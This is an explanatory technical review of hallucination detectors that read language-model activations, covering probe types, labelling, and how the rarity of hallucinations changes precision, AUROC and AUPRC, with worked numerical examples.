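# Evaluating hallucination detectors that read a model's activations when hallucinations are rare or topics are new

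## How a detector reads hallucinations from activations

A language model hallucinates when it produces output that is false or that its source material does not support. A hallucination detector is a program that scores a model's output and flags what is likely to be wrong. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors, groups them by the information they need. Black-box detectors need only the text. Grey-box detectors also use the probabilities that the model assigns to its words. White-box detectors use the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally while it processes the text.

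Researchers often test white-box detectors on datasets where about half the outputs are hallucinations and the topics match those in the detector's training data. In real use, hallucinations may be rare and the topics new, so a good published score can overstate how useful a detector will be.

### From a sentence to a flag

In *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations*, Rateike, Cintas and colleagues (2023) fed statements such as "Surrey is a city in Kenya", which is false, to OPT-6.7b, an open model from Facebook. The model splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through 32 layers. At every token, each layer computes a list of 4,096 numbers, called an activation or hidden state, from the lists that the layer below produced for that token and the tokens before it. If each word is one token, this six-word sentence yields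 6 × 32 × 4,096 = 786,432 numbers.

A detector uses only a small part of the activations. Information in a model like OPT flows only forwards along the sentence, so a claim about Kenya can affect the activation at "Kenya" but not the one at "Surrey", five words earlier. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested which positions are useful. They ran Llama 2 13B on a prompt that ended with the true statement that Toronto is in Canada, and saved the activations. Then they ran the same prompt with "Chicago" in place of "Toronto", swapped in the saved activations one at a time, and checked whether the model's answer moved from "false" towards "true". The swaps that mattered were at the city name, the statement's last word and full stop, and the very end of the prompt. They trained their detectors on activations at the full stop, partly because activations at the last word sometimes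 grouped by the word itself (all the statements ending in "China" together, true or false).

A detector's accuracy also depends on which layer it reads. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) tried five layers of OPT-6.7b and got their best average accuracy, 71%, from layer 20, compared with 64% from the last layer. They explain that the last layers mainly handle choosing the next word and the early ones low-level features of the text. In Llama 2 7B, the middle layer did best, at 83%.

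For longer answers, one option is to average the activations over all the answer's tokens, as Li and colleagues do. *Grounding Probes* (2026) does the same and leaves out the tokens of the question and source passage, since faithful and unfaithful answers share those. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) includes experiments that try to predict whether the model will hallucinate using only activations from before it starts generating the answer.

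Suppose the detector takes layer 20 at the last token. It now has a vector *h* of 4,096 numbers and has to turn it into one score. The commonest tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations, and the commonest probe is logistic regression:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here *w* is a list of 4,096 weights, *b* is a single number, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training uses activations labeled 1 for a hallucination or 0 for a correct statement, and adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is high for hallucinations and low for correct statements.

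A made-up example with three numbers instead of 4,096 shows the arithmetic. Let *h* = (0.8, −1.2, 0.5), *w* = (1, −0.5, 2) and *b* = −1. The weighted sum is 0.8 + 0.6 + 1.0 − 1 = 1.4, and σ(1.4) is about 0.80. The detector in *EnsemHalDet* (2026) flags anything that scores 0.5 or more, so it would flag this statement. With a threshold of 0.9, the statement would not be flagged. In *Grounding Probes*, the calculation takes under half a millisecond once the activations have been computed.

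Azaria and Mitchell reason that activations carry this signal because a model needs some internal representation of whether a statement is true to predict what comes next. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a likely continuation is that this is an old misconception, while after "The Earth orbits the sun", the text probably moves on to other planets. A model can still write a falsehood because it commits to one token at a time. Once it has written "Pluto is the smallest", few true endings remain.

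### Probes that learn from labelled examples

Logistic regression is one of several probes that need labels. Azaria and Mitchell used a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units and a sigmoid output. The network estimates the probability that a statement is true, so a low value suggests a hallucination. They called this method SAPLMA, but *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) uses the name for a logistic regression on a single layer's activations.

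Larger probes are not clearly better than simple ones. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), logistic regression was among the most accurate probes and neural networks were weaker. But *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) found that boosted decision trees, which can also capture non-linear patterns, slightly beat logistic regression. *Grounding Probes* argues for simple probes on principle, because a linear probe can pick up only what the activations already encode linearly, whereas a multilayer probe may compute the answer itself.

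The mean-difference probe is simpler still, because it involves no optimisation. Average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract. Marks and Tegmark write it as

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}, \qquad p_{\text{true}} = \sigma(\theta \cdot h)$$

where μ⁺ is the mean activation of the true statements, μ⁻ that of the false ones, and *h* is the activation after subtracting the overall mean. One minus this probability serves as a hallucination score.

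They give a second version for test data that resemble the training data:

$$p_{\text{true}} = \sigma(\theta \cdot \Sigma^{-1} h)$$

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation coordinate varies within a class and which coordinates vary together. Suppose there are two coordinates, and true statements average (1, 0) while false ones average (−1, 0). Then θ = (2, 0), so the plain probe ignores the second coordinate. But if the coordinates share noise, with Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]], then θ·Σ⁻¹ is (2, −2), and the corrected probe uses the second coordinate to cancel noise in the first. For an activation of (−0.5, −1.5), the plain probe computes −1 and gives a 27% chance of truth, while the corrected probe computes −1 + 3 = 2 and gives 88%.

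The mean-difference probe's noise correction depends on an accurate noise estimate, and the noise may differ on a new topic. Marks and Tegmark therefore used the corrected probe for tests on the training dataset and the uncorrected probe on other datasets. In the larger Llama 2 models, the mean-difference probe generalized to other datasets about as well as logistic regression.

### Detectors that learn without labels

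Labelling takes a lot of work, so some methods try to learn from unlabelled model output. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) takes pairs of statements with opposite truth values, such as a claim and its negation, and looks for a direction along which their activations lie far apart. It doesn't require labels for which statement is true. HaloScope, as described in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), first uses the structure of the activations to estimate which unlabelled outputs are probably hallucinated, then trains an ordinary classifier on those estimates.

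Methods that rely on guessed labels did worse than a labelled probe when Li and colleagues compared them by AUROC, the probability that a random hallucination scores higher than a random correct output, where 0.5 is chance. Averaged over question-answering sets on Llama 3.1 8B, the labelled SAPLMA probe scored 0.81, HaloScope 0.61 and CCS 0.56. *HaloScope* (2024) had reported 0.74 and 0.92 on two question sets, with an older model and different labels. Some of SAPLMA's lead probably comes from the test design, since Li and colleagues trained it on one part of each dataset and tested it on another part of the same dataset.

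Results for the same method can also differ. MIND, which trains on the model's own activations without human labels, scored 0.78 in that comparison. Hussain and Kantarcioglu re-implemented it and got between 0.48 and 0.67 on six datasets with Llama 3.3 70B.

### Detectors that compare against correct statements

The remaining family needs examples of correct output only. The detector stores their activations as a reference set and asks how unusual a new activation looks beside them. Rateike and colleagues do this one number at a time, by ranking each of the 4,096 values against the values that true statements produced. Other methods use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a new activation lies from the reference average and counts a deviation for more in directions where the reference set varies little:

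$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}$$

*Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) builds its reference from tokens in high-quality responses and averages the distance from that reference over every token of a new answer.

A large distance means only that the activation is unusual. Treating it as a sign of falsehood is an extra assumption, which could be wrong for a true statement about an obscure town.

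### Why most tests use open models

All these methods need a model's activations, which companies that sell access to closed models generally do not expose. Published tests therefore rely on models with downloadable weights. Li and colleagues used Llama and Qwen models. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested twelve open models of up to 72 billion parameters and note that they did not test proprietary ones.

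When a closed model's activations are unavailable, an open model can process the closed model's text, and a probe can read the open model's activations instead. Han and colleagues did this with long answers from GPT-4o-mini, which they split into single claims. Their probe reached an AUROC of 0.62 with the activations of a 3-billion-parameter Llama and 0.71 with those of a 405-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.73 and 0.76 on text that the Llama models wrote themselves. The method therefore works with some loss, but the open model's activations carry no direct trace of what happened inside the model that wrote the text.

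### Where the labels come from

Even a detector trained without labels needs them for testing, and the labelling rule determines what counts as a hallucination. Azaria and Mitchell built most of their true and false statements from tables. For example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" uses the value in hydrogen's row, and the false version replaces it with 34, from another row. Han and colleagues use an automatic checker that looks up claims in Wikipedia or through web search. Li and colleagues ask GPT-4o-mini to mark each response as correct, a hallucination or an abstention, and drop the abstentions. *HaloScope* counts an answer as truthful if it is similar enough to a reference answer.

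*RAGTruth* (2024) contains word-level annotations of answers that models wrote from retrieved documents. The annotations mark text that the documents don't support, so even a true sentence can count as a hallucination.

Human labels can also be debatable, even when the judges agree. Azaria and Mitchell asked three judges to check statements, and the judges agreed on 98% of them. All three marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, but Azaria and Mitchell point out that it is true in winter.

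### Supplied and generated answers

A supplied answer, such as "Surrey is a city in Kenya", is written by researchers and then processed by the model. In use, a detector is applied to generated answers, which the model produces itself. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes only on supplied statements, then tested them on 245 statements that OPT-6.7b had written, about half of them true. Accuracy at layer 20 was 60%, compared with 71% on supplied statements from topics left out of training.

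The threshold caused much of the problem. The probes classified about 70% of the generated statements as true, perhaps because a model's own sentences tend to sound plausible. When Azaria and Mitchell used 30% of the generated statements to choose a new threshold, the threshold for layer 28 rose from 0.5 to about 0.88, and accuracy at that layer on the remaining statements rose from 64% to 71%. Choosing a threshold this way requires labelled examples of the model's own output, which someone deploying a detector may not have.

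The gap can be much wider on HaluEval, a popular test set with ready-made correct and hallucinated answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe scored an AUROC of 0.96 with the supplied answers in the prompt, but 0.62 when the model wrote its own. They attribute the drop to differences in wording between the correct and hallucinated supplied answers. The same probe reached 0.91 on HaluBench, which they class as generated, so probes do not always fail on generated text.

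The term "teacher forcing" can mislead because papers in this area use it in different senses. Hussain and Kantarcioglu apply it to test sets that put ready-made answers in the prompt. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) uses "teacher-forced" for a single pass that feeds the model an answer it has already generated, in order to collect activations.

### Counting right and wrong flags

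Once a detector has a threshold, every output falls into one of four cells. Here is an invented test on 100 outputs, 10 of them hallucinations, which makes the prevalence 10%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Correct output | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Suppose a detector reads 100 outputs, 10 of which are hallucinations, and flags 8 of the hallucinations and 9 of the correct outputs. Its recall, the share of hallucinations it flags, is 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of correct outputs it flags, is 10%. Its precision, the share of flagged outputs that are hallucinations, is 8 of 17, or 47%. More than half of its flags are false alarms, even though it catches most hallucinations and flags few of the correct outputs.

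Accuracy, the share of outputs that the detector classifies correctly, is 89% here. A detector that never flagged anything would score 90%, so Rateike and colleagues prefer precision and recall when hallucinations are rare.

All these figures are calculated at one threshold. A higher threshold flags fewer outputs, so recall and the false positive rate fall or stay the same. AUROC and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve) summarise performance over every threshold.

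### Three meanings of "anomalous"

Papers on this subject often call hallucinations anomalies, and the word covers three different situations.

"Anomalous" can mean that hallucinations are rare, which is a property of the whole set of outputs rather than of any single output. The invented test above is anomalous in this sense, but many published sets are not, such as the four of six in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's comparison that are exactly half hallucinations.

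A high score can also mean that the activations are far from those of correct statements. Reference-set detectors rely on hallucinations having such atypical activations, which may not hold when a model confidently repeats a common myth. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested a score based on how much activations vary between ten sampled answers. Its AUROC was 0.27, well below chance, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. They attribute this result to myths producing low variation.

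A high distance score can also mean that the test topic is new to the detector, in which case correct statements are as unfamiliar as false ones. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that none of the methods it covers beat random guessing on data unlike their training data. Some distance methods try to correct for unfamiliarity. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes one that subtracts the text's distance to a broad sample of general text from its score, so that merely rare text does not score as high.

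Rateike and colleagues' experiment involves all three. Falsehoods were rare in their test set, making up 80 of its 800 statements about cities. Their method looked for activations that were atypical compared with those from true statements about cities. They compared it with a classifier trained on statements about inventions, chemical elements, animals and scientific facts, so the topic was new only to the classifier.

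## How the share of hallucinations changes each metric

The detector in the invented test caught most of the hallucinations, but more than half of its flags were false alarms. That share would change if the test contained more or fewer hallucinations, even if the detector stayed the same.

### Precision at different prevalences

Let *p* be the prevalence, *R* the recall and *F* the false positive rate. Out of *N* outputs, *pN* are hallucinations, and the detector flags *pRN* of them. The other (1 − *p*)*N* outputs are correct, and it flags (1 − *p*)*FN* of those by mistake. Precision is the number of right flags divided by the number of all flags, and *N* cancels:

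$$\text{precision} = \frac{pR}{pR + (1-p)F}$$

*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) derives the same formula from Bayes' theorem. The example below applies it to 10,000 outputs, holding recall at 80% and the false positive rate at 10%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Prevalence | Hallucinations flagged | Correct outputs flagged | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
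|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 500 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 800 | 900 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 80 | 990 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.90 |

Accuracy rises down the table while the flags become nearly worthless. Correct outputs dominate the count, and the detector gets 90% of those right.

The formula is easier to use in the form of odds. The number of right flags per false alarm is

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{R}{F}$$

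*R*/*F* is 8 for this detector, so at 1% prevalence it gives 8 correct flags for every 99 false alarms. For half its flags to be correct, *R*/*F* would have to be 99. At 80% recall, that means lowering the false positive rate from 10% to 0.8%.

People often ignore prevalence when they judge what a positive result means. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites Bar-Hillel's 1980 work on this mistake, known as the base-rate fallacy.

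*HalluPeer* (2026) provides real data for checking the formula, though its detectors read text rather than activations. Its test set contained 1,161 genuine peer reviews of scientific papers, in which expert annotators had found 20 hallucinations, a prevalence of 1.7%. A fine-tuned Qwen3-32B model found all 20, with a false positive rate of 22.1%. The formula gives a precision of 7.4%, which matches the 20 hallucinations among the 272 reviews the model flagged. Claude Opus 4.7, given only a prompt, had a recall of 85%, a false positive rate of 0.3% and a precision of about 83%. It missed three hallucinations, so the better choice depends on whether someone has time to read 272 reviews.

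The figures for fabricated references are similar. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of tools that check references, estimates that if 2% of references were fabricated, GPT-5.1 would have a precision of 4.0%, so 24 of every 25 flags would be false alarms. Even the best tool raises four or five false alarms for each fabrication it catches when 1–2% of references are fabricated.

*HALLMARK* also argues that a benchmark ranks the tools in the same order at any prevalence. This is true of precision at a fixed threshold, where the order depends only on *R*/*F*, but not of F1, as Brabec and colleagues show. For example, a more cautious detector than the one in the table, with a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 1%, has a lower F1 at 50% prevalence (0.66 against 0.84) but a higher F1 at 1% prevalence (0.40 against 0.14). Someone could therefore choose a prevalence that favors a particular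 detector.

### Metrics that cover many thresholds

The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest, with both rates climbing from 0 to 1. AUROC is the area under this curve, and it equals the pairwise probability given earlier, with ties counting as half.

Suppose a detector gives two hallucinations scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and three correct outputs scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3. The hallucination scores higher in five of the six pairs of one hallucination and one correct output, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUPRC is often computed by averaging the precision at each hallucination's score. The precision is 1 at 0.9 and 2/3 at 0.6, so AUPRC is also 0.83.

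Replacing each correct output with ten copies lowers the prevalence from 40% to 6%. The detector ranks 50 of 60 pairs correctly, so AUROC is still 0.83. But ten correct outputs now score above the second hallucination, so precision there drops to 2/12 and AUPRC falls to 0.58. The AUPRC of a detector that scored at random would fall from about 0.40 to about 0.06.

Recall at a fixed false positive rate is simpler than the area under either curve. It is the share of hallucinations the detector catches when its threshold is set to flag, say, 10% of correct outputs. It also doesn't change with prevalence, because each rate is computed from one class alone.

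In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to flag invented names, dates and citations in long answers. On Llama 3.3 70B, their probe had an AUROC of 0.87 and a recall of 0.65 at a 10% false positive rate. By the formula, those rates give a precision of 87% at 50% prevalence, 42% at 10% and 6% at 1%. Their best probes caught about 70% of hallucinated entities at the same false positive rate, which they judge too unreliable for production use.

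AUROC and recall at a 10% false positive rate can also rank detectors differently. Obeso and colleagues built a second kind of probe, trained together with small additions to the language model's layers (a technique called LoRA). On mathematics problems with the same model, the LoRA probe had a higher AUROC than the linear probe (0.875 against 0.864) but lower recall at a 10% false positive rate (0.65 against 0.69).

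The precision formula applies to labels as well as detectors. Obeso and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet label entities with the help of web search, and tested this labeller on paraphrased Wikipedia passages with planted errors. It caught 80.6% of the planted errors and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged entities as hallucinations. If those rates held on a set where 10% of entities were false, only 36% of the entities labelled as hallucinations would be hallucinations. Real answers may be easier or harder to label than the altered Wikipedia text, but when hallucinations are rare, labelling errors alone can make a test unreliable.

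### Tokens, claims and answers

Prevalence depends on what researchers count. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, count tokens, labeling each one as the onset of a hallucinated stretch of text, the continuation of one, or neither. In their test answers from SmolLM2, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, 2.4% of tokens (265 of 10,985) are onsets and 26.6% are continuations. Their simplest detector is a small neural network that reads the activations of one token at a time.

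| Token type | Prevalence (chance AUPRC) | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | 0.024 | 0.900 | 0.330 |
| Continuation | 0.266 | 0.716 | 0.460 |

The detector is much better at finding onsets than continuations by AUROC, but it looks better at finding continuations by AUPRC. The AUPRC comparison is misleading because the chance level for continuations is 11 times that for onsets. The onset score is about 14 times its chance level, while the continuation score is less than twice its own.

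The onset detector has an AUROC of 0.900, but about two in three of its flags are wrong at the operating point that Gupta and Buscaldi report. Its precision there is 0.32 and its recall 0.39, which imply a false positive rate of only about 2%. In another of their test sets, built from RAGTruth answers by Mistral 7B, onsets are 57 of 11,914 tokens, or 0.48%, and precision was 0.19. They ran each experiment with a single random seed.

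Hallucinations are more prevalent when the unit is a whole answer rather than a single claim, because one false claim is enough to make the answer a hallucination. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being false, an answer with 20 claims has a 33% chance of containing at least one false claim. The false positive rate also rises, so a detector's claim-level rates don't apply to whole answers. If a detector flags each correct claim with a 10% chance, independently of the others, a system that flags any answer containing a flagged claim would flag 88% of fully correct 20-claim answers.

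*HALLMARK* warns about this for citations. It cites GPTZero, a company that makes AI-text detectors, which found hallucinated references in 53 of 4,841 papers (1.1%) at the NeurIPS 2025 conference. If each paper had 40 references and each of those 53 papers had one hallucinated reference, about 0.03% of all references would be hallucinated.

The labelling rule also affects the share of hallucinations. Lawal, Oli and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, tested models that answer questions about images of the gut, and counted a response as hallucinated if it contained even one clinical error. Under that rule, the share of hallucinated responses ranged from 44% to 77% across five models, and a more lenient rule would have lowered it.

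### Converting a precision to the prevalence in use

*Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) describes how researchers build test sets by keeping every example of the rare class and throwing away much of the common one. The rare class is then overrepresented, so the precision they report is too high.

If a paper gives the recall and the false positive rate, the formula gives precision at the expected prevalence. If it gives only precision, the reader can adjust it using the odds of a hallucination in the test set and in use. For example, a detector with a precision of 0.80 on a set that is half hallucinations makes 4 correct flags per false alarm. If 5% of outputs in use are hallucinations, the odds of a hallucination drop from 1:1 to 1:19. The odds that a flag is correct drop by the same factor, from 4:1 to 4:19, so precision falls to 4/23,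 or 17%.

Recalculating AUPRC for a different share of hallucinations requires the individual scores. If hallucinations make up a share *q* of the test set and *p* of the outputs in use, each hallucination has a weight of *p*/*q* and each correct output a weight of (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). The weighted counts give the precision at each threshold. With *q* = 50% and *p* = 2%, the weights are 0.04 and 1.96.

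The alternative to weighting is to delete examples until the test set has the right prevalence, which wastes data. Brabec and colleagues tried this with an image classifier that detects agama lizards, which were in 0.1% of their images. To estimate performance at 1% prevalence, they randomly deleted images without agamas and repeated this 30 times. The precision-recall curves varied considerably across the 30 subsets, although each had 5,000 images. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), which covers detectors for AI agents that an attacker has taken over, reports that deleting examples gave an uncertainty interval 2.46 times as wide as weighting did.

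Converting a metric to a different share of hallucinations doesn't correct a poorly measured false positive rate. Brabec and colleagues point out that with 10,000 correct outputs and a true false positive rate of 0.1%, a test will produce only about 10 false alarms, so a few more or fewer would change the estimated precision a lot. A test with 100 correct outputs gives almost no information about false positive rates below 1%.

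The conversion also assumes that *R* and *F* stay the same in use, which requires the test set to contain the same kinds of hallucinations and correct outputs as real use. The study of hijacked agents tested the effect of changing the kinds of harmless cases. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. At a 2% attack rate, its precision was 0.117 when all the harmless cases were ordinary and 0.039 when all were hard cases that resembled attacks. When 27% were hard cases, it was 0.076, or about 12 false alerts for each true one. For a hallucination detector, the hard cases might be true statements that look unusual, such as facts about obscure places. If a test set contains too few of them, the converted precision will be too high.

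### Moving a probe's threshold

A probe's probabilities depend on the share of hallucinations in its training data. For example, a logistic regression trained on data that is half hallucinations gives probabilities that are too high when hallucinations are rare. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) calls this prior probability shift, meaning that the share of each class changes while the examples within each class look the same. This often happens because researchers deliberately balanced the training data. Bayes' rule can correct the scores without retraining.

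For a logistic regression the correction is one addition to the constant *b*. If *q* is the prevalence in training and *p* the prevalence in use, then

$$b' = b + \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The made-up probe in the previous section had a weighted sum of 1.4 and a score of 0.80. If half of its training examples were hallucinations but only 10% of outputs in use are, the correction is ln(1/9), or −2.2. This lowers the sum to −0.8 and the score to 0.31, so the output is probably not a hallucination. At 1% prevalence, the correction is −4.6 and the score is 0.04.

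Raising the threshold has the same effect as lowering the scores. A corrected probability of 0.5 matches an original score of 0.9 at 10% prevalence and 0.99 at 1%. A cut-off of 0.5 on the corrected probability is right only if a missed hallucination and a false alarm are equally bad. If a miss is nine times as bad, the detector should flag anything with a corrected probability above 0.1, which at 10% prevalence matches an original score of 0.5.

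Some training methods weight the examples so that the two classes count equally. In that case *q* is 50%, whatever the data contained.

This correction doesn't change the ranking of outputs, so it doesn't affect AUROC, but it can change which detector looks better at a fixed threshold. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) describes a model that beat its baseline on F1 when both used a threshold of 0.5. The model led only because its probabilities were generally higher, and the lead disappeared when each used a threshold chosen on its own training data.

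Someone deploying a detector may not know the prevalence of hallucinations, but can estimate it by labeling a small pilot sample. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) does this for a medical prediction model. It adds a constant to every score's log-odds (the weighted sum, for a logistic regression), chosen so that the average score equals the share of positives in the sample.

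Without labels, the prevalence can sometimes be estimated from the detector's scores. *Inference with generalizable classifier predictions* (2021) tries a range of candidate values, corrects all the scores as if each candidate were the true prevalence, and picks the candidate closest to the average of its corrected scores. The search has to exclude 0 and 1, because they always match their own averages. The method also relies on the scores having been accurate probabilities on the training data, and on examples within each class looking the same as they did there, which a new topic may well violate.

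Azaria and Mitchell's probes scored the model's own statements too high, although about half of the statements were true. The scores had shifted for some reason other than prevalence, so correcting for prevalence would not have fixed them, and only labelled examples revealed the shift.

Even a well-recalibrated detector will not match its test scores on every metric when prevalence changes. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), F1 differed from its value on the development data by up to 0.46 without recalibration and by up to 0.35 with it. Recalibration improves the decisions, but F1 is calculated partly from precision, which depends on prevalence.

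### The dispute over which metric to prefer

Gupta and Buscaldi make AUPRC their main metric because AUROC can be too optimistic when hallucinations are rare. Lawal and colleagues make AUROC their main metric because AUPRC is more sensitive to prevalence. Both concerns are valid, and the endoscopy benchmark illustrates the second. On one model, the RadFlag method had an AUROC of 0.37, which is worse than chance. Its AUPRC was still 0.73 because 76.5% of that model's answers were hallucinations, so even random scoring would give an AUPRC of about 0.765.

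Many researchers regard AUPRC as the better choice whenever one class is rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that this is wrong. They rewrite the two areas in a common form:

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t\left[F(t)\right], \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\frac{F(t)}{A(t)}\right]$$

Here *t* is the score of a randomly chosen hallucination, *F*(*t*) is the false positive rate with the threshold at *t*, and *A*(*t*) is the share of all outputs that the detector flags at that threshold. Both areas average the false positive rate over the hallucinations, but AUPRC first divides each rate by *A*(*t*). Because *A*(*t*) is small when the threshold is high, mistakes near the top of the ranking lower AUPRC more than mistakes further down.

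If a detector ranks ten outputs by score and the only two hallucinations come second and sixth, AUROC is 0.69 and AUPRC is 0.42. Moving the first hallucination up to the top raises AUROC to 0.75 and AUPRC to 0.67. Moving the other from sixth to fifth also raises AUROC to 0.75, but raises AUPRC only to 0.45. McDermott and colleagues prove that, in general, swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, while AUPRC rises more the higher the pair is ranked.

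The choice of metric should depend on what the detector is for. AUPRC suits uses where false alarms are a serious problem and only the highest-scoring outputs get attention. AUROC suits uses where the main danger is missing a hallucination, since the hallucinations likely to be missed have low scores. McDermott and colleagues also recommend AUROC for comparing models when nobody knows yet how they will be used. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) favours it too, based on simulations that varied the prevalence.

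One literature search found 424 papers that claim AUPRC is better for rare classes. Of these, 167 gave no source, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. The source cited most often makes a different point, that precision-recall *curves* can be more informative. A curve shows the trade-off between precision and recall at every threshold, while AUPRC reduces it to one number.

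AUPRC has another drawback when the data mix groups with different prevalences, as data covering several topics usually do. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups in which 5% and 1% of cases were positive. When they repeatedly chose the change that most improved overall AUPRC, the detector got better mainly on the group with more positives, and in one version it got worse on the other group. Choosing by AUROC improved the detector on both groups. On four real datasets the effect was weaker and the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences.

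Brabec and colleagues make a good case against AUROC because much of the area under the ROC curve can come from high false positive rates, where nobody would run a detector for a rare event. McDermott and colleagues focus on which model to prefer, and for that purpose a high AUROC isn't a problem if it ranks the models correctly. They don't deny that it can mislead people about how useful a detector will be.

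A prospective user can judge whether a detector's flags are worth reading from its precision at the planned threshold and expected prevalence, but not from its AUROC. Recall at a low false positive rate is better than either metric for comparing detectors. Unlike AUROC, it ignores the part of the ROC curve where the false positive rate is too high to be useful, and unlike precision, it doesn't change with prevalence. But a 10% false positive rate is too high at 1% prevalence, because at least nine in ten flags would be wrong even if the detector caught every hallucination.

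The metrics can disagree even within a single experiment. Gupta and Buscaldi chose which layers to read by measuring how far apart the activations of hallucinated and factual tokens lie. When they tried a random set of layers instead, the detector's AUPRC for onsets rose from 0.330 to 0.380 and its AUROC fell from 0.900 to 0.854. One random set and one training run are weak evidence about which layers are best, but the result shows that the answer could depend on the metric.

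### Different kinds of hallucination

AUROC depends on which kinds of hallucinations there are, but not on how many. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan and colleagues (2026) asked four models each question three times and counted a question as hallucinated if none of the three responses contained the correct answer. They called a hallucination a Ghost if at least two responses gave the same wrong answer, and Flickering if all three differed. In one Ghost, a model said three times that Masahito Noto plays baseball, when the reference answer is football.

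The overall AUROC is a weighted average of the scores for the two kinds:

$$\text{AUROC} = \pi_G\,\text{AUROC}_G + (1-\pi_G)\,\text{AUROC}_F$$

where π_G is the share of hallucinations that are Ghosts. The formula is exact for any detector, since AUROC is an average over hallucinations and each one is either a Ghost or Flickering.

The detector scored each question by how much the three answers disagreed. On questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, two of the models had almost the same hallucination rate, 50.0% for LLaDA and 49.5% for Dream. But 77.4% of LLaDA's hallucinations were Ghosts, against 30.3% of Dream's. For LLaDA, the detector had an AUROC of 0.506 on Ghosts and 0.963 on Flickering, so its overall AUROC was 0.774 × 0.506 + 0.226 × 0.963, or 0.61. For Dream, the AUROCs were 0.511 and 0.881, and the weighted average was 0.77. The detector did about the same on Ghosts in both models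 and worse on Flickering in Dream. Its overall AUROC was still higher for Dream because a larger share of Dream's hallucinations were Flickering, which is easier to detect.

Some of the gap between the two kinds is circular, because agreement between answers both defines a Ghost and lowers the detector's score. Darshan and colleagues therefore kept the groups fixed and scored the answers by how much their overall wording or meaning varied. Ghosts were still harder to detect in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, with AUROC lower by 0.08 to 0.29. The share of Ghosts is less certain, because a stricter test of whether two answers mean the same thing cut LLaDA's share on TriviaQA from 77% to 44%.

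When a model repeats the same wrong answer, comparing its answers reveals little, so activations are a natural thing to try. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tests this on questions about company filings that require a calculation, with FinQA as the main test set and Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B as the models. An answer counts as correct if it is within 2% of the reference, allowing for differences such as percentages versus decimals. Wang had each model answer every wrongly answered question eight more times, and called an answer confident if all eight new answers agreed with it. Between 15% and 23% of the confident answers were wrong, depending on the model.

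The probe was a logistic regression on activations from two-thirds of the way through the network, averaged over the answer's tokens. Wang compared it with the probabilities of the model's output tokens and the model's own judgement of whether the answer was true.

| Confident answers on FinQA | Wrong | Probe AUROC | Best output signal AUROC | Probe AUPRC | Best output signal AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
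| Qwen3-8B | 23% | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19% | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

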